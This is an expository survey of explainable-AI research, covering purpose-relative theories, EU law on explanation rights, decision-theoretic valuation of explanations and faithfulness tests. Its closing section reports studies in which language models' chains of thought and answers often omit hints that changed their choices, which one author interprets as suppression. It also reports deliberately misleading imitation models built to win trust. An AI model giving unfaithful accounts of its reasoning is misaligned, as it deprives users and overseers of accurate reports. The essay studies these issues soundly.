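In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik uses these roles to work out what an explanation method should achieve. Operators mainly need to know *what* the system does, meaning which outputs follow from which inputs. People affected by a decision want to know *why* it came out as it did. Developers ask *how* the system computes its outputs and *where* in the network a particular step happens, because they may have to change it. A saliency map might help answer a why-question without showing a developer which layer to repair.

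*Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022), by Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson, defines explainability in terms of an audience. Roughly, a system is explainable to some people to the extent that someone can give them information that lets them draw the conclusions they need for their purpose. Nyrup and Robinson apply this to a model that predicts whether patients with severe disorders of consciousness will recover. When two doctors disagree about whether such a model is explainable, the definition makes explicit what they disagree about. They may agree on every technical fact but disagree about what doctors should be able to do, such as catch a mistaken prediction or justify a prognosis to the family.

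Oliver Buchholz's *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats explanation methods as tools, to be chosen after stating what needs explaining, to whom and with what goal. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether saliency maps are good explanations in general. This resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's demand that a test should fit the claim, but Buchholz is concerned with choosing the method as well as testing it. The account is only as good as the goals people give it. If a bank wants fewer complaints, for example, a soothing explanation may serve that goal very well.

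Some researchers now want AI systems to tailor explanations themselves. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (Liu, Li and Briskin, 2026) is about explanation in general rather than explanations of AI. In one of its scenarios, a company's computer network has a weakness. Legal staff want to know whether it breaks data protection law and whether anyone has already exploited it, while IT staff want to see the possible routes of attack. An AI agent would give both groups the same finding, but it would estimate each reader's knowledge and interests and adjust the presentation as they ask questions. Liu and colleagues present this as a vision and leave open how the agent could reliably tell whether a reader has understood.

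### Must a useful explanation be true?

In all these accounts, the person and the purpose determine what needs explaining, but the accounts differ on whether the answer must also be true. Van Fraassen requires a true answer, although he thinks one can accept a scientific theory without believing everything it says about unobservable things. Achinstein's explainer tries to give the listener knowledge, and nobody can know something false. Zednik requires an explanation to identify things that the system's behaviour really depends on.

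In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Andrés Páez argues that a completely true explanation is out of reach for many machine learning models, and that researchers should aim for understanding instead. Science often produces understanding with descriptions that are strictly false, such as the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. Páez therefore favours understanding a complicated model through simpler ones that approximate it.

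How much error is acceptable in an explanation depends on what the person will do with it. Suppose a short decision tree gives the same answer as a bank's neural network for 95 of every 100 applicants. The network contains no such tree, so the tree is a false description of how the network works. It may still help a loan officer predict most of the network's answers. But for the other five applicants, it may give the wrong reason for a refusal, and an applicant who acts on that reason may wait a year, reapply and be refused again.

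Nyrup and Robinson's account seems to allow such simplifications, as long as people can still draw the conclusions they need. On Buchholz's account, an explanation must be true to the model when the goal requires it. An auditor looking for discrimination needs such an explanation, but a teacher introducing students to credit scoring may not.

Kitcher and Salmon's objection is strongest against accounts that weaken the link between explanation and truth. If usefulness alone makes an explanation good, and reassurance counts as a use, then a false but comforting story can be a good explanation. Defenders of these accounts can count only purposes that a misleading explanation would fail to serve, such as predicting what the system will do next or getting an unfair decision overturned. One group of researchers makes this precise by measuring what an explanation adds to a decision. Another concludes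 that accuracy about the model should come first, whatever the explanation's purpose.

### What people like and what they need

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) found reasons for designers to be careful about asking users which explanations they prefer in order to learn what they need. They compared 96 students taking a university AI course with 83 people recruited online who knew nothing about programming or AI. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and relying on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava.

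Three robots ran the same program and made identical moves. One gave reasons for its moves in plain English, another only announced them (for example, "I will move right"), and the third displayed unlabelled numbers. These numbers were *Q-values*, the program's estimates of how good each available move was. Participants watched all three robots succeed and fail, then ranked them on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance.

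The robot that gave reasons did best overall, and the one that gave numbers did worst. But the AI students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, even though they found the numbers harder to understand. Many took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm at work and expected to be able to use them for debugging. But the numbers were Q-values, which show which move the program rates highest but not why.

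On every measure except intelligence, people without AI training preferred the announcing robot to the one with numbers. They had no clear preference on intelligence, and some were impressed because they couldn't understand the numbers. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Both groups were mistaken, since all the robots were equally intelligent.

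The most popular explanations, the reasons in plain English, also have a problem, because they came from a language system designed to produce the kind of plausible explanation a person might give for the same moves. The numbers, which people liked least, actually determined the moves.

Ehsan and colleagues measured only impressions and did not ask anyone to predict a robot's next move or find out why it had failed, so the study can't show which explanation would have helped people most. The groups were similar in age and education but differed in more than AI training, since one came from a single university and the other from a website for paid online tasks. Still, the study shows that both experts and lay people can value an explanation for information it doesn't contain. A developer may well need numbers, but also labels for them and a way to trace where they came from.

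What people prefer also depends on their situation. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, asked people which kinds of explanation they preferred for targeted advertisements and for loan decisions. Counterfactuals were generally unpopular, but less so when a loan had been refused. Miller's finding that people ask contrastive questions therefore doesn't mean that they always like contrastive answers.

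Ramon and colleagues had expected this pattern because people tend to prefer positive information. A counterfactual tells approved applicants how they could have been refused, and refused applicants how they could have been approved. Refused applicants may also be able to act on this information, so the explanation they prefer may also be the one they need, but the study measured only their preferences.

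### When the purpose is to contest a decision

European law has adopted a standard of this kind for people affected by automated decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that rating.

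The court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the agency might tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

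The court derived this standard from the purpose of the right. The GDPR allows people to express their point of view on an automated decision and to contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding how it was made. A formula might suit an auditor but would be little use to most customers. The words "actually applied" also make the standard stricter than Páez's account on one point. A clear and persuasive explanation would not meet the standard if it described a procedure that the agency had not used.

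The court also provided for a different audience when a company believes the information contains trade secrets. The company must then give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses an AI system to make a decision. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and access to public benefits, but not critical infrastructure. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the Act's preamble, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.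 Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so the GDPR remains important for decisions like the one about the phone contract.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the sections that classify high-risk systems and set out the main duties of their providers and users. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but the right it grants depends on which systems count as high-risk.

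## The view that an explanation is worth what it adds to a decision

Buchholz advises people to choose an explanation method for a stated goal. They still need a way to measure how well the method serves that goal, and how well any method could serve it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to address this problem. They value an explanation by how much it improves the decisions of the people who receive it. They presented a revised version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

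Experiments often find that explanations hardly help. Hullman points out in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the paper, that such a result is hard to interpret. The explanation may have been poor, or the task may have been one where no explanation could improve people's decisions.

### Putting numbers on a decision

Guo and colleagues describe a task with four ingredients:

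- the *state* (*s*), a fact that matters and that the person doesn't know, such as whether a patient has a disease;
- the *action* (*a*), which the person chooses, such as whether to do a biopsy, an operation to remove a tissue sample;
- the *utility* *u*(*a*, *s*), a score for each combination of action and state;
- the *signal* (*v*), everything the person sees before choosing, such as an X-ray, a model's prediction and perhaps an explanation.

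Researchers also need to know how often each signal occurs with each state, which they estimate from past cases.

In the paper's medical example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Leaving the patient alone scores a fixed amount in between, here 0.5. Suppose, using invented frequencies, that 30 of every 100 patients have the disease and 40 show a certain sign on their X-ray. If 70% of those 40 have the disease, then 28 patients have both the disease and the sign, and 2 have the disease without the sign.

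The yardstick is an imaginary reasoner who knows these frequencies, never miscalculates and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Without a signal, the reasoner has to treat all patients alike. A biopsy for everybody scores 0.30 on average and a biopsy for nobody scores 0.50, so the reasoner operates on nobody. This gives the *baseline*:

*R*(∅) = maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)] = 0.50

Here E means the average over patients, and maxₐ means the best choice of action. A reasoner who sees a signal *V* can choose separately for each value *v* that it takes. This gives the *rational benchmark*:

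*R*(*V*) = E[ maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*] ] = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58

The reasoner operates only on the 40% with the sign. Nobody who sees the same sign can do better on average. The difference of 0.08 is the sign's *value of information*, which is how much seeing it before choosing improves the average result.

### Three values of an explanation

The *theoretic value* is *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), where *X* is everything the person can see about the case. In the example it is 0.08. It is the same for every explanation method, because it measures only how much there is to gain from telling patients apart. Guo and colleagues recommend calculating it before running any experiment. If it is close to zero, researchers should look for a different task.

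The *human-complementary value* is *R*(*A* ∪ *X*) − *R*(*A*), where *A* stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. It measures how much useful information those decisions leave out. Suppose a doctor overlooks the sign and never operates. Those decisions are the same for every patient, so they contain no information and the value is the full 0.08. If a second doctor already operates on every patient with the sign, the value is 0.

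The *behavioural value* is the difference an explanation makes to people's actual scores. Researchers measure it by comparing people who receive the explanation with people who don't. If an explanation leads the first doctor to act on half the signs, the doctor operates on 20 patients in 100, of whom 14 are ill, and scores 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54. The behavioural value is then 0.04, half of what was possible.

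| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Operate on everybody | 0.30 |
| Operate on nobody | 0.50 |
| Act on half the signs | 0.54 |
| Act on every sign | 0.58 |

Comparing people with the ideal reasoner can show that they leave much of the available information unused. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, using existing data on people trying to spot faked videos. An AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the obtainable information value. People's decisions contained about 15% without the AI's predictions and only about 30% with them.

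The human-complementary value can mislead, however, because it measures the information in people's decisions, not how good the decisions are. A doctor who reads the sign backwards and operates only on patients without it scores 0.22, but the decisions reveal exactly who has the sign, so the human-complementary value is zero. An explanation that corrected the mistake would add 0.36, far more than the theoretic value. Hullman advises going on to an experiment only if the theoretic and human-complementary values are both high, which would rule this explanation out.

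Estimating the benchmark from real data is also difficult. Guo and colleagues applied the biopsy scores to a large hospital dataset, using blood tests for heart trouble as the state, and found a theoretic value of about 0.12. No two X-rays are identical, so a reasoner who had memorised the past cases would seem to know every answer. The team therefore grouped similar X-rays, which makes the benchmark depend on the grouping. If the doctors in an experiment see the original images, which contain more detail than the groups, the benchmark may no longer be an upper limit. Guo and colleagues recommend using the grouped signals in the experiment too, but this would be hard to arrange with radiologists.

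### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

The paper's central result, Proposition 1, is that an explanation produced by a fixed procedure from the input and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Most saliency maps, feature attributions and counterfactuals fit this description.

For a given X-ray and prediction, the procedure yields the same explanation whether the patient is ill or healthy, so seeing it can't change the reasoner's estimate of the probability that the patient is ill. The best action and the expected score therefore stay the same. The explanation can't do harm either, since the reasoner is free to ignore it. Guo and colleagues derive the result from a theorem of David Blackwell's. Roughly, if one can produce a signal from another signal without looking at the state, it is never worth more than the original in any decision. In the biopsy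 example, a map that highlights the sign leaves the ideal score at 0.58.

By the same argument, an ideal reasoner with all the model's information gains nothing from its prediction, so a hospital staffed by ideal radiologists would not need the classifier. The proposition therefore does not count against explanations in particular, but it does imply that their value depends on the limits of the people who use them.

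Guo and colleagues consider several such limits. Some people perceive the input imperfectly, like the doctor who overlooks the sign, and an explanation may make the same information easier to get. Others form the right beliefs but choose inconsistently, and may use an explanation to judge whether to follow the prediction. But someone who knows nothing about how inputs relate to outcomes can't judge the explanation, and would need one that directly gives information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

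*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) illustrates the general point with the example of a safe that holds a secret. The standard calculation assigns no value to learning the first 20 digits of the safe's combination, because they don't change anyone's beliefs about the secret. But the digits are worth something to a person with limited time or computing power.

### When the premises fail

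The ideal reasoner knows how often every pattern in the input occurs with every outcome. No doctor knows this, not even one who reasons flawlessly. Guo and colleagues write that offering people such an explanation "assumes irrationality", but it only has to assume that they lack some of this knowledge. A careful doctor who has seen 50 cases of a disease might learn from a model trained on 50,000 that a faint shadow matters.

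*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of such learning from research on fake hotel reviews. A model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review of a Chicago hotel was fake. This seems absurd until one knows that people who invent a stay tend to leave out specific details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who works this out has learned something about fake reviews in general.

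The proposition also assumes that the person sees the model's inputs. If the model used a blood test that the doctor hasn't seen, an explanation that mentions the result gives even an ideal reasoner new information.

A more important premise is that the unknown is a fact about the case rather than about the model. Suppose an auditor wants to know which of two equally common classifiers a hospital has installed. One relies on the edge of the lung and the other on the chest drain, but they give the same score to a particular X-ray. Even an ideal reasoner who sees only the X-ray and the score will identify the classifier correctly only half the time. A faithful saliency map would identify it by showing which of the two features it used.

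The proof fails here because the explanation now depends on which classifier the hospital has, which the auditor doesn't know. For the same X-ray and score, the two classifiers produce different maps, so the auditor can't work out the map from the X-ray and score alone. An unfaithful method that always highlighted the lung would still be useless. So when the decision is about the model, even an ideal reasoner can benefit from an explanation, provided that it reflects how the model works.

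Chen and colleagues reach a similar division in a different way. They prove that an explanation derived only from the model can help people predict the model's answer. Once people have seen the answer, though, the explanation can't help them judge whether that answer is correct unless they bring some knowledge of the task. For example, suppose an alien who knows no human language has to sort articles by topic. If the word "basketball" is highlighted, the alien can learn that the model links this string of characters to sport, but not whether the model is right to do so. A developer who knows the correct topic can use the same highlight to find out why the model makes mistakes.

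In one demonstration, Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones, then picked one at random to continue each test text. The task was to identify a fact about the chosen model, namely whether it had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate patterns, and each pattern came with a short description. Guo and colleagues treat explanations of this kind as determined by the input and output. But two models can produce the same continuation with different internal activity, so Proposition 1 does not automatically cover this task.

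In the demonstration, a language model, Qwen3-14B, made the judgements in place of people, with and without the explanations. The same model had also written the descriptions. The demonstration shows how to apply the calculations to an audit, but it is not evidence that human auditors would benefit.

### Real and random highlights

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment with people. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people recruited online to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. On their own, people were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. With the answers of an AI system that was right 87% of the time, their accuracy rose to 61.9%.

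Some participants saw an explanation with the AI's answer. One kind was a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the most weight in the model. Another was a pair of similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. As a check, another group saw heatmaps with words shaded at random. In the reanalysis, compared with the AI's answer alone, accuracy rose by 0.10 with real heatmaps, 0.08 with pairs of reviews and 0.07 with random heatmaps.

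Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Explanations had almost no effect on accuracy in that experiment. The human-complementary value accounts for the difference between this result and the one for fake reviews. People can usually tell whether a reviewer liked something, so their decisions already reflect most of the information in the text. With fake reviews, people who saw the AI's answer were still 25 percentage points less accurate than the AI, so they left a lot of information unused.

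A large gap leaves room for improvement, but people can close part of it without understanding anything. Participants shown real heatmaps agreed with the AI on 78.7% of reviews. If they had agreed equally often when it was right and when it was wrong, they would have been correct 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71% of the time, compared with the 72.5% they achieved. For random heatmaps, the same calculation gives 67%, compared with about 69% in the experiment. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from people following the AI more often, whatever was highlighted. Simply telling participants that the AI was 87% accurate raised their accuracy to 74.6%, more than any of the explanations did.

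The random heatmaps were useful by the decision-theoretic standard because they led people who did no better than chance to follow an AI that was usually right. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, following it more often would have made their decisions worse. The behavioural value of an explanation therefore depends on the AI system and the people using it. Comparing real heatmaps with random ones comes closer to measuring what the highlighted words contributed, and that difference was only about 0.03.

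Guo, Wu and colleagues tested an explanation designed around the information people miss. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. They disguised two useful facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", which the AI could use but people could hardly interpret. Seeing the AI's estimate alone reduced people's error by 5.96 percentage points, and adding ordinary feature attributions did no better, at 5.88 points. When the display also highlighted the features that gave the AI information missing from people's guesses, the error fell by 6.94 points. The researchers acknowledge that they built this gap in knowledge into the task, so the result is a proof of concept.

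### Must people be able to check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that when an AI system advises a person on a single decision, an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the person verify the system's answer.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI answers that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can quickly check one that has been drawn. People can then accept the correct answers and spend their effort on the mazes where the AI went wrong, so a person and the AI together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. Verification need not be complete, and they expect that a drawing of 90% of the path would still help. But if the drawn path runs into a wall, there may still be another way through.

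An explanation that highlights part of a text may let the reader verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted source, the reader can check the answer by reading the highlighted statement. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader has to read the rest of the review to find that the reviewer thought the film was terrible.

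Fok and Weld list 29 results from published experiments. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, which researchers call *complementary performance*. Only three of the other 24 results reached that level, and in those three, people also reached it when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public.

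Fok and Weld disagree with Guo and colleagues partly because they use different standards. Both describe the fake-review experiment accurately. Fok and Weld list it as a failure because people with heatmaps were right 72.5% of the time, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Guo and colleagues count the improvement over people without heatmaps.

They also disagree about how explanations can work. Guo and colleagues hold that an explanation can help without containing any direct information about the answer, if people know enough about the features to use it. In the biopsy example, pointing out the sign raises the doctor's score from 0.50 to 0.54, even though it doesn't verify the disease, since 30% of patients with the sign are healthy.

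Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes expose a mistake, as when an AI justifies a diagnosis of lung cancer by highlighting something outside the lung. They think this rarely helps, because AI systems often make mistakes for reasons that look plausible. A correct answer can also come with a bad reason. A doctor who notices the bad reason may wrongly reject the answer, or will at least have to start the diagnosis from scratch.

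The biopsy example shows that "only" is too strong as a general principle. Fok and Weld's claim is more accurate as a summary of the experiments up to 2023, at least for complementary performance. They limit it to advice on individual decisions and leave out debugging and audits, where people often need to find out something about the model itself.

Like decision theorists, Fok and Weld judge a choice by what people could know when they made it. They criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it depends on whether the AI turns out to be right. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and the AI gives the same advice about both, but one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, it was appropriate to follow the advice in one case and not in the other, although no lender could have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would ask whether the lender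 had reason to expect the AI to do better than the lender's own judgement.

### Unknown scores and purposes that are not decisions

All of these calculations need a utility function, and people often don't know what it should be. In the biopsy example, leaving a patient alone scores 0.5 whether or not the patient is ill, which many doctors would dispute. Raising that score to 0.6 cuts the theoretic value from 0.08 to 0.04. At 0.7 or above, the theoretic value is zero, because a 70% chance of disease no longer justifies an operation.

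Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value under a range of scoring rules and reporting the worst case. In this example the worst case is zero, because some of those rules require more certainty than the sign provides. The method is more informative for comparing two signals. If one does at least as well as the other under every rule in the range, researchers can prefer it without choosing a utility function. The method doesn't help with decisions for which past cases are a poor guide, such as whether to invest in a company unlike any before it, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit such decisions.

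This view can accommodate explanations that people want only out of curiosity. Researchers can treat a belief as an action and score it with a *proper scoring rule*, under which people expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. Someone who is merely curious about a self-driving car could predict its next move and be scored on accuracy, which amounts to forward simulation. But somebody still has to decide that accurate predictions are what the curious person wants.

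Accountability is harder to express as a score. One reader of Hullman's post observed that radiologists who answer for their decisions may reasonably refuse to use a system they can't review, however accurate it is. Another imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. The explanation would have made their decisions worse as measured by later regret, but they may have had good reason to want it. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the chosen score leaves out something that matters. She added that, as far as she can tell, such cases aren't why the vaguer work on explainable AI is vague, since researchers struggle to state clear goals even for tasks that a score would suit.

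## The view that truth to the model comes first

In the fake-review experiment, heatmaps that shaded words at random helped people almost as much as real ones. Some researchers see such results as a reason not to judge explanations first by their usefulness. If people can benefit from an explanation that has nothing to do with the model, the benefit doesn't show that the explanation is true to the model, and somebody has to check that separately.

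### Why approval is not evidence of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness because they can't see how the model arrived at its output, and that anyone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation wouldn't need one. People who approve of an explanation are probably comparing it with how they would have solved the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests that compare explanations with reference answers from people, such as a radiologist's outline of a collapsed lung. When a model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation should show the bad reason behind it.

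The exception is when researchers build a model whose behaviour they largely know in advance, as in the experiment with classifiers trained on X-rays with different proportions of chest drains. They can then tell whether an explanation is right, but only because they know what they put into the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't accept better decisions as evidence of faithfulness either. They imagine a system whose heatmaps shade random content words when the model's output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and reject the others, so their decisions would improve, although none of the shading reflects what the model used. The improvement would come from the system's information about whether the output is correct. A label reading "probably wrong" would help people in the same way without pretending to explain the model,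 but a test based only on people's decisions would not distinguish the label from the fake heatmap. Milder versions of this problem could easily arise by accident, whenever explanations happen to look better for correct outputs.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, raises a related concern in response to Doshi-Velez and Kim. Herman calls an explanation *descriptive* if it matches the model as closely as its format allows, and *persuasive* if it gives up some of that accuracy to suit the reader. People more readily understand and trust models that match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation can score higher in a user test because it contains the same mistake. Researchers then copy the highest-scoring methods, perhaps without knowing why they scored well. Herman warns that this bias could also distort the hidden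 factors that Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to find.

One of Herman's remedies is to produce explanations in two steps. A researcher might first fit a decision tree to the model as closely as possible, which could take 40 levels, and then cut it to 10 so that people can read it. Formal measures can test the first step without any users, and the researcher can see how much accuracy the second step loses. Herman argued for this approach but did not test it.

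*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats being understandable and being true to the system as separate requirements. It proposes four principles: a system should give reasons for its outputs, the intended recipients should understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the outputs, and the system should operate only within the limits of its design. People can understand an explanation that misdescribes the system, so meeting the second principle doesn't guarantee meeting the third. Phillips and colleagues let the required detail vary with the audience, just as a neuroscientist describes a finding differently to a colleague and to friends. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about explanations that give false reasons, and an explanation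 can leave out detail without doing that.

### Saliency maps that barely depended on the model

The weight-randomisation test that the XRAI method failed on chest X-rays comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Adebayo and colleagues applied it to other kinds of images, including a photo of a bird. They randomised the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, and also randomised each layer on its own.

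A second test used a network trained on images whose labels had been shuffled. The network memorised over 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. A saliency map that depends on what makes an image a "7" or a "shoe" should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed in the first test, no matter how many layers were random. GradCAM passed, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. For some other methods, the outcome depended on how one looked at the map, because the bird remained visible after randomisation but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones.

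The maps from the failing methods also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a model or training data. An outline of the bird is roughly what people expect a bird classifier to use, so they could easily approve of such a map.

Even this test of faithfulness refers to a purpose. Adebayo and colleagues reject a method when it is insensitive to something "the task at hand" depends on. A map that doesn't change with the weights can't help anyone debug a model, but it might be acceptable for another task.

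Later work weakened the case for the test. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the results depend on the data and the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that maps with no useful information can easily score well. It also found that randomizing a network's upper layers tends to leave strong signals from the lower layers intact, so even a good map may change only partly. The test can still give reason to doubt a method, but it can't show which of two methods is more faithful.

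### Empty and misleading explanations that people trusted

In an older psychology experiment, a researcher asked people at a library's copying machine for permission to go first. For a small job, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a nutrition app. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, and ten saw placebos, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the app used the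 details to work out calories and nutritional values, and saw how certain the recommendations were.

| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups were too small for firm conclusions. The placebo text also told people that they would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal, and some may have chosen the salad for that reason. The app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so the "real" explanations were more detailed than the placebos but equally unfaithful, since they described calculations that never took place.

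An explanation's appearance can also reduce trust. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019) that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, even though they could see how often it was right.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, set out to mislead people. Their example was bail, where a US judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and their top choices were earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored those top two choices. The model consisted of readable rules, so they could also show it to students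 directly.

They then generated three imitations of the model, each a different set of rules that gave the same output as the model for 97% to 99% of defendants. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it. Of those who saw the real model, 9.1% said they would, compared with 10% for an imitation that included race and gender, 70% for one that used none of the four disputed facts, and 88% for one that left out race and gender and used the two facts the students wanted. Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are very large.

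The imitations matched the model so well because other facts about a defendant can substitute for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can be perfect. If two features always have the same value, a rule that uses one gives the same outputs as a rule that uses the other. High agreement between an explanation and a model therefore doesn't show that they rely on the same facts.

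### Language models and their stated reasons

Most of these experiments are older than today's language models, which write a fluent explanation of their own output on request. Many also write a *chain of thought*, a text that works through the problem before the final answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness varied with the model and the dataset, and concluded that people can't generally trust self-explanations.

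A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, individual models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Earlier research had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Hints that appealed to someone's opinion were among the least acknowledged in Young's study, at 53.9%.

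A keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Someone who reads only the answer would often miss it. Young interprets the gap as the models suppressing what they had recognised, although final answers are usually shorter and leave out a lot anyway.

How a model is trained seems to matter. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. But a missing mention may not prove that an explanation is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the cue. For instance, a cue might lead a model to look again at answer C and find a good argument for it, and that argument might settle the answer.

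Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

One study measured how much a model's explanations help observers predict its answers. The gain is the percentage by which explanations reduce wrong predictions. If observers predict 80% of the answers correctly without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, the gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that models have some information about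 themselves that outsiders lack. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. The observers were also language models, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations would help people.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point rise in how often the edits worked. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in two families of open models but no clear trend among the leading commercial ones. They suggest that size stops mattering much once a model is moderately capable.

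In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tests a stated reason by removing the problem it names. A model chose between films based on short profiles and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence mentioning the death, the model switched to that film. When the added sentence was irrelevant but of similar length, the model kept its original choice. The stated reason therefore seems to have affected the model's choice in this case.

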